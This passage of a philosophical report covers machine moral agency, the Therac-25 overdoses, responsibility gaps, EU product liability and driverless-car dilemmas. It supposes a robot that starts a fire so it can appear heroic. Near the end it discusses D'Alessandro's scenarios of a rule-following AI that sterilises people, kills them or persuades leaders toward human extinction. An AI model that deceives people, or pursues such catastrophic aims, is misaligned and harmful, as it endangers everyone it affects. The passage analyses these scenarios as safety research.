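Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders avoided all these questions in 2004 by defining moral agency without any reference to a mind. Their definition depends on what they call a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It is interactive, meaning that it and its environment can affect each other.
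- It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a direct stimulus from outside.
- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent of this kind is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. It needs no feelings, intentions or free will. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of a good action, although the search is a game to the dog and nobody holds it morally responsible. When a program causes harm, people can likewise identify it as the source and modify, disconnect or delete it.

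*Coleman’s Kantian Computers* applies this approach to Kant. It finds that an earlier attempt to extend his theory to computers gives too little detail about what kinds of beings could be rational, and proposes using levels of abstraction and a "ladder of autonomy" to assess whether a being is a moral agent.

Kant asks who has duties and whom we can blame. Floridi and Sanders's definition does not answer this question, because they do not claim that their agents have duties or can be blamed. In this report's terms, the dog and the program are non-agents that do good or harm. The definition is still useful because it lets an investigator trace harm to a particular system without first settling whether the system has a will.

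Other behavioural criteria are closer to Kant's question. Chakraborty and Bhuyan describe the Moral Turing Test, which Allen and colleagues discussed in 2000. An interrogator talks about morality with a person and a machine. If interrogators can't tell them apart more often than chance, the machine counts as a moral agent. Current language models could probably do very well on this test. But in the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Sanwoolu objects that a system can imitate a moral agent without being one.

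White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, gives an example that supports her. A cleaning robot stops sweeping to rescue a neighbour's cat from a burning house, and witnesses are inclined to regard it as a moral agent. But a cunning robot might have started the fire to look like a hero, and the witnesses would see the same rescue. Kant would expect this, since he thought we can never be certain of the motives behind an action, even our own.

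### Would it be wrong to build a Kantian agent?

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that even if engineers could build a machine with a will of its own, doing so would violate the ethics they wanted it to follow. White presents the argument as a dilemma in which the engineers fail either way.

If they do not give the machine autonomy in Kant's sense, it remains a tool that needs human direction. One of Tonkens's examples is a military robot that cannot withhold fire when it receives sound orders to shoot. It may be reliable, but it is no Kantian agent. If the engineers do give it autonomy, Tonkens sees several problems:

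- They build the machine to serve human purposes. They therefore treat a rational being merely as a means, which the formula of humanity forbids.
- They ask the machine to obey a law that does not permit its own creation, while exempting themselves from that law. Tonkens calls this hypocritical.
- The machine would apply the categorical imperative to its own case and find its existence "morally abhorrent".
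- It would deserve the rights and respect due to any other person, and Tonkens assumes that people who work on machine ethics do not want to grant them.
- It would be free to do wrong, although its makers wanted a robot that never does.

The objection about means is weaker than it looks because Kant forbids treating people "merely" as means. A couple may have a child partly in the hope that it will one day run the family farm. That hope alone does not wrong the child, though ignoring what the child wants would. Likewise, an engineer who created a rational machine for a purpose and afterwards let it refuse would not wrong it simply by having had that purpose.

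The claim that the machine would be disgusted with itself is even weaker. A child whose father tricked its mother into a sham marriage exists because of a wrong, but the child has done nothing wrong and has no reason to find itself abhorrent. A machine that reasoned well would likewise distinguish condemning its makers' act from condemning itself.

White answers Tonkens partly by appealing to conscience. Kant writes that a person who has followed his conscience has done all that anyone can demand of him. White infers that engineers who create an autonomous machine in good conscience, and allow it to exist as an end in itself, do not violate the categorical imperative. He also relies on Kant's idea of a kingdom of ends, an ideal community whose members make the laws they obey. Nothing in this idea prevents a machine from joining, as long as it takes the community's ends as its own.

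The appeal to conscience adds little to the reply to Tonkens. An engineer may be sincere and still act on a maxim that fails Kant's test, just as a slave owner could have had a clear conscience. The condition that the machine exist as an end in itself is enough to answer Tonkens without any mention of conscience.

White goes further, drawing on Versenyi's argument that creating such machines may be a duty. If we can bring more moral agents into the world, failing to do so would neglect one of our natural gifts. But Kant's duty to develop one's talents is imperfect, so someone who could build a moral robot but became a violinist instead would have done nothing wrong.

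Benossi and Bernecker argue that we may deliberately prevent robots from becoming moral agents. We must not do this to a child, because a child already has the potential for practical reason. Some Kantians extend moral concern to animals because animals have preferences and things can be good or bad for them. Benossi and Bernecker think that robots have no preferences and that nothing can be good or bad for them, so they are not moral patients and have no claim to moral development. The formula of universal law also permits a maxim of keeping robots as they are, because we can both imagine and will a world in which everyone acts on that maxim.

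Their argument works for machines that have no preferences and no potential for a will. It would be much less convincing for a machine that had begun to develop a will, since the reasons for protecting a child's development might then apply to it. Somebody would have to decide when a machine had reached that point, with no better evidence about its inner life than White's witnesses have about the robot that rescued the cat.

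White doesn't claim that a Kantian agent would be safe, and he accepts Versenyi's view that nobody could build in enough knowledge to make a robot harmless in every conceivable situation. Versenyi thought the only way to make such robots safe for people was to give them a human moral structure, which would also let them choose badly, as humans can. White compares engineers to parents and would hold them responsible both for how they bring up their "offspring" and for what the offspring do.

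The comparison with parents shows how much a business would have to do under his answer to Tonkens. Parents are supposed to raise a child who can eventually leave home. A company that created a Kantian agent and treated it as an end in itself could not sell copies of it, retrain it whenever customers complained, or delete it when a better model was ready.

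## The Therac-25: deaths caused by software that intended nothing

A machine can kill people without having any of the capacities Kant required of a moral agent. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, three of whom died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and government files. They had to infer much about how the manufacturer developed the software because there was never an official investigation, as Leveson later pointed out in *Medical Devices*.

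### Six overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, and hospitals installed eleven. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. To reach deeper tumours, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a target to produce X-rays. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the stronger beam could hit the patient directly.

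| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of her arm and shoulder |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November, with a ruined hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts and kept a minor disability |
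| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Became paralysed and died five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications of the overdose |

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills half the people who receive it. The figures in the table are rough because doses varied enormously when different clinics simulated the faults.

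### The faults in the software

The patient at Tyler in March 1986 needed electrons, but the operator typed "x" for X-rays, as she did for most patients. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The overdose then came about as follows:

1. When she first reached the bottom of the screen, the program began setting up the machine for X-rays. This included adjusting several magnets, which took about eight seconds.
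2. The program was supposed to watch for corrections during that time. But it cleared the flag that switched this checking on as soon as it had dealt with the first magnet.
3. The operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, so this part of the program missed it and kept the X-ray settings.
4. Another part of the program read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
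5. The software apparently never compared the two, and the beam came on at X-ray strength with no target or filter in its path.

The operator typed fast enough to trigger the fault. Her screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The reading was low because the radiation had overloaded the detectors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.

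Leveson and Turner write that the software "lied" to the operators, and they are right to use quotation marks. The false reading had the same effect as a lie, since it led the operator to do something she would never have done had she known the truth. But nobody meant to deceive her, and the software did not act on a maxim, so Kant's test could not be applied to the reading.

The last accident at Yakima had a different cause. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for shining a light on the patient to line up the treatment.

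The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same editing fault as the machine at Tyler. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began practising on it, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited. The Therac-20 had independent hardware interlocks that kept the beam from turning on in a dangerous state, and nobody was hurt. AECL had left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

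### What the manufacturer did

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine left out programming errors. The hospital physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the beam could come on without spreading properly, and its engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch design and claimed safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic's parent foundation recommended a separate device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time.

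In February 1986 AECL told the hospital in Yakima that the Therac-25 could not have caused its patient's burns and that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although the company already knew about the patient in Hamilton. A month later its engineers told the hospital in Tyler that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault. Independent engineers found no such fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Four days later the machine gave a second patient there a fatal dose.

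Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator to reproduce the error, and they found that it depended on how fast she edited. AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the switch, but did not describe the danger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the letter inadequate and demanded a plan to correct the machine. AECL was still revising this plan when the last accident happened. The final version, in July 1987, included several hardware safeguards independent of the software.

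### Harm without an agent

On the counterfactual account of harm, which is common in philosophy, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. The first patient at Tyler had come for his ninth treatment after the removal of a tumour. With the prescribed 180 rads, he would presumably have gone home as he had eight times before. The overdose paralysed both his legs and his left arm, took away his voice and eventually killed him, so on this account it clearly harmed him.

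This account supports a short argument that harm does not require moral agency:

1. Whether an event harms a person depends on how that person fares, compared with how they would have fared without it.
2. The comparison does not depend on what the cause of the event knew, wanted or was free to choose.
3. Something that knows, wants and chooses nothing can therefore do harm.

Whether the operator deserves blame depends on what she knew and what she could have done. This comparison leaves out those facts, and we can't learn them from the patient's injuries. She testified that she had been told about so many safety mechanisms in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. If she had typed the same keys on a Therac-20, she would have blown a fuse and hurt nobody, without being any more careful.

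The counterfactual account also helps explain how the machine harmed each patient. According to the autopsy, the woman in Hamilton died of her cancer, so the overdose harmed her by causing pain and destroying her hip, but not by killing her. The man who died at Yakima also had terminal cancer. His survivors sued, claiming that he had suffered unnecessarily and had died sooner than he otherwise would have, which is a counterfactual claim. The size of that harm depends on how long he would have lived without the overdose, which nobody could know.

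Hospitals complained that the Therac-25 also gave some patients 10% to 30% too little radiation. Such a patient was probably worse off than with the full dose but better off than with no treatment, so on this account, whether the machine harmed him depends on which alternative we use for comparison. Cases where either of two faults would have been enough to kill a patient are also a problem for the account, as they are for HERA's test for causes. Philosophers disagree about how to handle such cases, but a better comparison would not make harm depend on the machine's state of mind.

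Some writers on law use "harm" more narrowly, to mean a setback that also wrongs the victim. In that sense, a machine that is not a moral agent cannot harm anyone. But a patient needs protection from a burn whether or not it wrongs him, so the wider sense is the one that matters for safety.

Sanwoolu similarly argues that AI systems don't become moral agents just because their actions have moral consequences. If a falling rock kills someone, the death matters morally and legally, but the rock has not acted immorally. If banking software accidentally overpays a customer, that also has moral consequences, but nobody holds the software morally at fault. Unlike the rock, the software has a specification, so we can say that it worked incorrectly. The same is true of the Therac-25, but "incorrectly" is an engineer's criticism and doesn't imply that the machine had a duty.

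With the overpayment, the bank loses and the customer gains at first. But if the customer spends the money in good faith and then has to repay it, the error may harm the customer too. In either case, we identify the harm by looking at who is worse off, not at the software's motives.

### Did only the engineers do harm?

Causing a harm, being responsible for it and being blameworthy for it are different things. A critic who said that the Therac-25 was only a tool, and that the people who built it did the harm, would be treating them as the same, though the critic would be partly right, since the software's role excuses nobody.

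Causing harm requires less than being responsible or blameworthy for it. The software caused the overdoses as literally as an avalanche kills skiers. The operator's quick correction and the patient's decision to keep his appointment were also causes. Being responsible here means having to answer for what happened by explaining it, putting it right or paying for it. A company can be responsible for its product even if it took every reasonable care. Being blameworthy requires fault, which usually means that someone knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently.

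The software was a cause of the deaths, but it was neither responsible nor blameworthy, and Kant would have said that nobody could impute them to it. AECL was responsible for its machine, and there is a strong case for blaming it, especially for what it did after the first accidents. It told hospitals that overdoses were impossible without having established this, and it failed to pass on reports of injuries. The one programmer who developed the software over several years is harder to judge. He left AECL in 1986, and lawyers in one of the lawsuits could find out nothing about his education or experience.

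Leveson and Turner warn against looking for a single cause. They point out that people can call almost any accident human error, even the failure of a worn-out part that somebody should have replaced, so the label explains little. They find "computer error" nearly as useless, because it suggests that the only remedies are perfect software or no software. The contributing factors they list include the missing interlocks, poor programming practices, unrealistic risk estimates and the lack of a procedure for following up reports. Blaming the engineers alone would have missed some of these, and fixing only the fault found at Tyler did not address the one at Yakima.

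### Matthias's responsibility gap

People could be blamed for the Therac-25 deaths, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn will sometimes do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Matthias starts from the principle that a person is responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who had control of an ordinary machine. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles work, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because the user could not have expected it. He thinks the same rule works for programs that people write line by line, since the programmer can inspect and correct every statement. By his account, then, the Therac-25 does not fall into the responsibility gap.

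A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates. Matthias imagines a later version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that tries different ways of walking and learns that galloping saves its battery, then gallops around a flat and injures a child. The parents only switched on a toy, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. He also imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. Such systems learn by trial and error, which makes some mistakes unavoidable. Nobody can fully check what a neural network has learned, because it contains no list of rules to read. Matthias thinks society depends too much on such machines to give them up.

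The Therac-25 casts doubt on the contrast he draws. Its programmer could in principle have inspected every line, but evidently did not foresee what would happen if someone corrected a letter within eight seconds. Leveson and Turner say that almost all complex software can behave unexpectedly under some conditions. If failing to predict a particular error does not excuse the manufacturer of a conventional program, it should not automatically excuse the manufacturer of one that learns.

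The manufacturer only needs to foresee the kind of danger, which is often possible. Sony could realise that a robot that varies its movements might run into a child, and limit its speed, without predicting that it would gallop. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a company might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings about their dangers, but he calls this a different point. It seems to be the main point, because most decisions about safety come before the accident. His argument is strongest when a company has taken every reasonable precaution and the machine still does something that nobody could have anticipated.

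Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept that there is a problem but divide it into four gaps. Matthias's is a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability occurs when nobody can explain to those affected why something happened, and a gap in public accountability occurs when officials cannot explain it to citizens. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, when the people who should prevent harm don't recognise or act on that obligation. AECL's conduct suggests that this last gap can occur without a learning machine. The company had no proper procedure for following up accident reports, and patients suffered because of it.

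Another reply is that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. The manufacturer, the hospitals and the regulators could all have done something to prevent the later Therac-25 accidents. The difficulty is dividing responsibility among them, and sharing it can itself be a problem because each can blame the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the related point that responsibility becomes harder to assign as a system grows more complex.

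A third reply is to assign responsibility before anyone switches on the machine. A machine has no right of its own to act freely among people, so whoever uses it for their own purposes gives it permission and must answer for what it does. This settles who has to answer, but it doesn't show that the person deserves blame for something unforeseeable, and perhaps nobody does. Matthias himself says that when a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. But if a machine injures a child, somebody still has to pay for the treatment.

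### Compensation without blame

The law can require payment without finding anyone at fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction published in May 2026 changed it.) Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

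The directive covers software, whether it runs on a device or customers use it over the internet, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. It does not cover information, such as the contents of an e-book, or free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

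Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. Pure financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not support a claim by themselves. The child injured by the robot dog could therefore claim, but the executive in the lift could not. Neither could a lender who loses money because a script sent false promises, although other laws might help.

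A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Side effects of a correct dose of radiation would not by themselves prove a defect. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product. The European Union gives the example of someone who operates machinery without concentrating, which is close to the typing mistake at Tyler. Courts must also consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. In response to Matthias's argument, the preamble states that manufacturers who design products able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

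The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. This can be very hard when the manufacturer has all the technical information. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The directive also contains presumptions, all of which the manufacturer may try to rebut:

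- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is known to be defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if proving them would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what they cannot prove is at least likely.

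These rules would have helped the first patient in Marietta, who had obvious radiation burns but could not have known about a fault in the code. In a case about an AI system, a claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the system works.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, that the defect probably arose later, or that the defect resulted from complying with the law. The second defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Makers of components and people who modify products have some other defences. A victim's own fault can reduce the manufacturer's liability, but a third party's act cannot, so under these rules AECL could not have paid less by pointing to the operator's keystrokes. Claimants normally have three years to sue from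 when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

The most important defence for learning systems requires the manufacturer to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control. The test is objective, so it would not be enough that the company's own engineers had found nothing. AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54 at first, but a hospital physicist did so with some practice.

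This defence may succeed if no test could have revealed a learning system's dangerous behaviour, and the victim then gets no compensation from the manufacturer. Member states can remove the defence, but new measures must be limited to particular kinds of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. Member states can also use compensation schemes to pay victims when nobody is liable. Matthias says societies already do something similar after accidents that are nobody's fault, spreading the cost through taxes and insurance.

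## The driverless car: should a non-agent keep to rules or minimise harm?

The people who program a driverless car may have to decide in advance whom it will injure, which nobody at AECL did with the Therac-25. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it comes round a bend. If it stays on course, it will kill three people in the road, and if it swerves, it will kill one person on the pavement. Counting deaths favours swerving, but a rule against killing might not. In HERA, whether the equivalent pull of a lever was permitted depended on how the modeller defined using someone as a means.

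A moral theory is deontological if its duties don't depend mainly on how good the results are. Kant's is the best-known example. In consequentialist theories, only results matter. Many deontologists think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard (2023), in *The New Trolley Problem*, illustrates this with Bob, who has a poisonous snakebite and will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. Intuitively, he may not clear the road by pushing a boulder onto Victor, who is trapped on the slope below. But if the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, Bob may drive on instead of stopping it with his car. In both cases Victor dies, and he could survive only if Bob died instead.

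The choice between three deaths and one is a poor test of this distinction. Woollard argues that a driver who skids towards a pedestrian and is too frightened to swerve still does harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. A human driver in the first example would therefore kill three people by staying on course or one by swerving, so a rule against killing gives no reason to prefer staying.

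A second case with the same numbers shows more clearly how keeping to rules differs from minimising harm. The car is taking three patients (one in Woollard's version) to hospital down a narrow road, and one person is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the patients will die before they can be treated, but if it drives on, it will kill the trapped person. Minimising deaths therefore requires running that person over, which a constraint against doing harm forbids.

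### An argument for minimising harm

In a 2017 chapter called *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that the world would go best if robots minimised harm. As Woollard reports it, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. An agent must be able to act intentionally, which means acting for a reason.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude such as a belief or a desire.
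3. Such attitudes require consciousness, which machines lack, at least for the immediate future.
4. Machines are therefore not agents, and nobody can praise or blame them.
5. The only moral claims that apply to machines are about how good or bad their effects are.
6. The best state of the world is therefore one in which they act as consequentialists would, producing the best results they can.

They describe a "continuum of agency" that runs from intentional human actions to natural disasters, and place autonomous machines nearer the disasters. Nobody accuses a landslide of breaking a rule, and if it is going to bury one of two villages, we simply hope it buries the smaller one.

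The third step is disputed. The philosopher Christian List, whom Woollard discusses, thinks that driverless cars have beliefs and desires, and that someone could design a morally responsible one. But the argument could work without this step, because its conclusion depends only on the car having no duties, and a car might have beliefs and desires without having duties.

A bigger problem is that if the car has no duties, it has no duty to minimise harm either. "The car should drive on" can only mean that it would be better if it did, just as it would be better if the landslide missed the larger village. But unlike the landslide, the car has to be programmed by somebody, and that person does have duties.

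### The duties of the designer

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves accept this point. They imagine a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha, and find it hard to see why designing and deploying it would be less wrong than killing her directly, since the programmer's intentional action is clearly connected to her death. It may therefore be wrong to build the robot that would behave best. But they think that under certain kinds of uncertainty, people may build a consequentialist robot even if deontology is true.

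The reply about designers therefore doesn't refute the claim about robots, but it does show that the claim alone can't settle how to design them. How much the reply rules out is less clear, because the programmer of a car, unlike Agatha's killer, doesn't know who will die. Suppose that in the first case each of the four people is equally likely to be in any of the four positions. Each then has a 3/4 chance of being killed in such a crash if cars always stay on course, but a 1/4 chance if they always swerve, so all four would have reason to choose swerving beforehand. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, suggests a justification of roughly this kind, on which we may impose certain risks on people who stand to benefit and would reasonably consent.

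The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to be the one on the pavement. But people who usually walk or cycle alone would be sacrificed more often than people who go about in groups, and they might reasonably refuse. The odds are also the same in the hospital case and in the case of a surgeon who kills one healthy person to give organs to three others. Deontologists generally reject the surgeon's plan, so they can't hold that a designer has wronged nobody just because everyone's odds are better.

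### Sanwoolu's reply

Sanwoolu answers Talbot and his colleagues with her distinction between constraining a system by a rule and holding the system accountable for following that rule. An engineer could build a car to always stop for a person in the road, and nobody would have to blame the car if it failed to stop.

This is right, but it doesn't answer the claim by Talbot and his colleagues that a world of harm-minimising robots would be better. They don't deny that someone could build a rule-following robot, and they think designers may sometimes be obliged not to build a harm-minimising one. In the hospital case, Sanwoolu's distinction shows that the car could keep to the rule, but not why it should when stopping leads to two more deaths than driving on.

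*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* recommends a Kantian approach in which people who build self-driving cars start from what Kant calls duties of right, or justice, and leave aside his duties of virtue. For Kant, an action is rightful if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. A car can meet this condition without motives, since the condition is about outward conduct. The condition also covers the freedom of the person in the road, who has the same claim to it whether a human or a machine is driving.

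### What the victim is owed

Woollard develops the idea that the victim's claim matters, and her reply meets the argument most directly. On her account, my body and belongings are really mine only if other people generally may not interfere with them against my wishes, and if I may withhold them from others. A laptop would not really belong to me if anyone could use it whenever they liked, or if I had to type strangers' work on it whenever this helped them more than it hurt me. The first condition is a constraint against doing harm, and the second is a permission to allow it.

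The person trapped in front of the hospital car owns their body just as much as if a human were driving. If the constraint exists partly to protect that person, the car's lack of duties doesn't imply that only the results matter.

Woollard recognises an obvious difficulty. Lightning can kill someone without infringing their rights, and a driverless car is not quite like either lightning or a human driver. She thinks there may be no single correct way to classify it, and that society may have to adopt a convention. We could treat some person, such as the owner, as doing whatever the car does, as we already do with drivers. Or we could treat the car as if it were an agent. Woollard thinks either would be a legitimate extension of existing practice, and that the constraint really would apply once the new practice was in place.

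Talbot and his colleagues could ask why society should adopt a convention under which two more people die in the hospital case. A defender of Woollard would have to say that respecting what belongs to the person in the road matters independently of the number of deaths. A consequentialist would deny this, but would deny it for human drivers too. The disagreement is then about whether deontology is true, and the fact that the car is not a moral agent no longer helps either side.

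That fact matters more for the permission to allow harm. Bob may drive past Victor because Bob would die if he stopped, but an empty car has no life to protect. If it could block the boulder by driving into its path, the only loss would be the owner's car. A driverless car might therefore have to follow stricter rules than a human driver about rescuing people, but the same rule about running them over.

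### Eggert on handing over the decision

Eggert also starts from the premise that autonomous systems have no duties, and argues that it raises a puzzle about rights. Philosophers usually assume that someone violates a right only by breaching a duty. If a car kills a pedestrian, and nobody can trace the death to a human breach of duty, nobody seems to have violated the pedestrian's rights. She considers three responses and finds problems with all of them.

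We could treat the death as bad luck, like being struck by lightning. But people whose rights are violated normally have a claim to compensation, and Eggert doesn't want victims to lose that claim because a machine made the decision. We could instead follow the philosopher Judith Thomson, who held that rights can be violated without a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't be subject to a moral constraint and so can't violate a right.

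Finally, engineers could build machines that act as though they had duties, which is close to what Sanwoolu proposes. Eggert replies that complying with a duty requires "moral receptiveness", which includes recognising that something moral is at stake and wanting to get it right. This is a good reason not to call the machine a moral agent, but a weaker objection to the design, because a car can avoid hitting a pedestrian without being morally receptive.

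Eggert also argues that machines and people should sometimes follow different rules. A person need not give up their life to save five strangers, but a government must value all its citizens' lives equally. A regulator might therefore have to forbid a driverless car from favouring its passengers in a crash, even if a human driver in the same situation could permissibly favour themselves.

Her parallel argument about weapons is less convincing. Soldiers who kill innocent people are sometimes partly excused because they were under duress or knew too little. She infers that because weapons can't be excused, they need much more restrictive rules. But people need an excuse only when they have done something wrong. The rule against killing innocent people could be the same for both, even if only soldiers can be excused for breaking it.

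Eggert raises the possibility that delegating an otherwise wrong act to a machine could make it permissible. Suppose someone could save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, and part of the reason may be the attitude the person shows by pushing him. A robot has no such attitude, so that part of the wrong would be missing. Eggert suggests basing the machine's rules on the victim's rights rather than on the agent's attitude, as in "never kill civilians", which is close to Woollard's solution. One could add that an engineer who puts a robot on the bridge in order to have the man pushed already has the objectionable attitude.

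Eggert mostly asks whether people may let the car decide, rather than what it should do. She argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing, which is why we would not appoint a psychopath as a judge. But she doesn't think this settles the matter, because if driverless cars would greatly reduce deaths, it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more deaths just to have a wrongdoer to hold to account.

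### Would a system that followed deontological rules be safe?

A car has few options in a crash, and a rule that makes it stop is easy to understand. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that deontological principles could make much more powerful systems dangerous. He calls a system morally aligned if plausibly moral rules largely guide its behaviour, and safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. He concentrates on catastrophes such as human extinction.

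A system can have one of these properties without the other. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers who know to ignore it may be quite safe. D'Alessandro thinks safety should take priority when the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because extinction is irreversible and nobody could be certain that a system had the right moral principles or applied them correctly.

#### Avoiding harm

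The first principle he examines is that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Many deontologists accept something like it because stricter views, such as Kant's, would forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million. The danger comes from applying it to having children. Suppose a harm counts k times as much as a benefit of the same size. An act with benefits B and harms H is then permissible only if

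B > k × H

Imagine a life with 100 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. Creating that life is wrong if k is 10, because the weighted harm is 200, but permissible if k is 2, because the weighted harm is 40. With a high k, a system's rule would imply that people should not have children even if it rated most lives as good. This is a version of anti-natalism, which the philosopher David Benatar defends on the more pessimistic ground that most lives are very bad.

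D'Alessandro also discusses the "paralysis argument" of Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Many everyday acts slightly change when children are conceived, and therefore which children are born. A car that pauses at a crossing might do this, and would then be a partial cause of everything those children suffer over their lives and of the harm they do. If doing harm is much worse than allowing it, the car should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro agrees with the philosopher Unruh's reply that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act, judged beforehand, doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm.

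The argument against having children depends on what "harm" means. In D'Alessandro's version, any pain that someone helps to cause is a harm. The argument fails on the counterfactual account, which fitted the Therac-25 injuries, because a child who would otherwise not have existed is not worse off for being born. A designer could build the counterfactual account into the system, but the system would then not classify creating a person whose whole life was agony as a harm.

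Even a system that accepted anti-natalism might only refuse to help people have children, or switch itself off, since deontological rules usually forbid each agent to kill but don't require anyone to minimise the number of killings in the world. D'Alessandro replies that the system might expect people to use it, or a successor that it regards as itself, to help fill the galaxy with new people. If it aims to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might then kill the 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more. He cites several philosophers who accept that we should sometimes violate a few rights now to keep ourselves from violating more later.

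D'Alessandro thinks a system that could not commit any wrong along the way might still sterilise people, if its rules allowed it, or persuade a few leaders that humanity ought to die out. He counts extinction through persuasion as a tragedy because a system with superhuman persuasive skill would have produced the decision.

The mass killing D'Alessandro describes requires a system that accepts anti-natalism, treats helping to create people as its own wrongdoing, and is willing to kill now to prevent wrongs later. A rule against killing anyone now, whatever the system expects to do later, would remove the last condition. Kant's perfect duties are closer to such a rule than the moderate principle is. Forced sterilisation would also violate the formula of humanity, since the victims could not agree to it, but honest persuasion would probably remain permissible. Strict rules therefore avoid much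 of the danger. However, a strict system would let a million people die if it could save them only by killing one, which is the problem that made philosophers prefer moderate rules.

#### Consent and reasonable rejection

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Almost everyone would reject a principle that required human extinction, but some philosophers argue that having children seriously harms people who can't consent to it. D'Alessandro points out that a system certain of this conclusion might regard anyone who disagreed as unreasonable.

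That danger comes mainly from the system's certainty. A utilitarian system equally sure of a false belief could be just as dangerous, and a contractualist system that treated human disagreement as evidence against its own view would be much less dangerous. D'Alessandro's point about voluntary extinction is stronger. He cites the philosopher Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious contractualist objection to it, so a persuasive contractualist system might have no objection to arguing for voluntary extinction.

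#### Refusing to add up deaths

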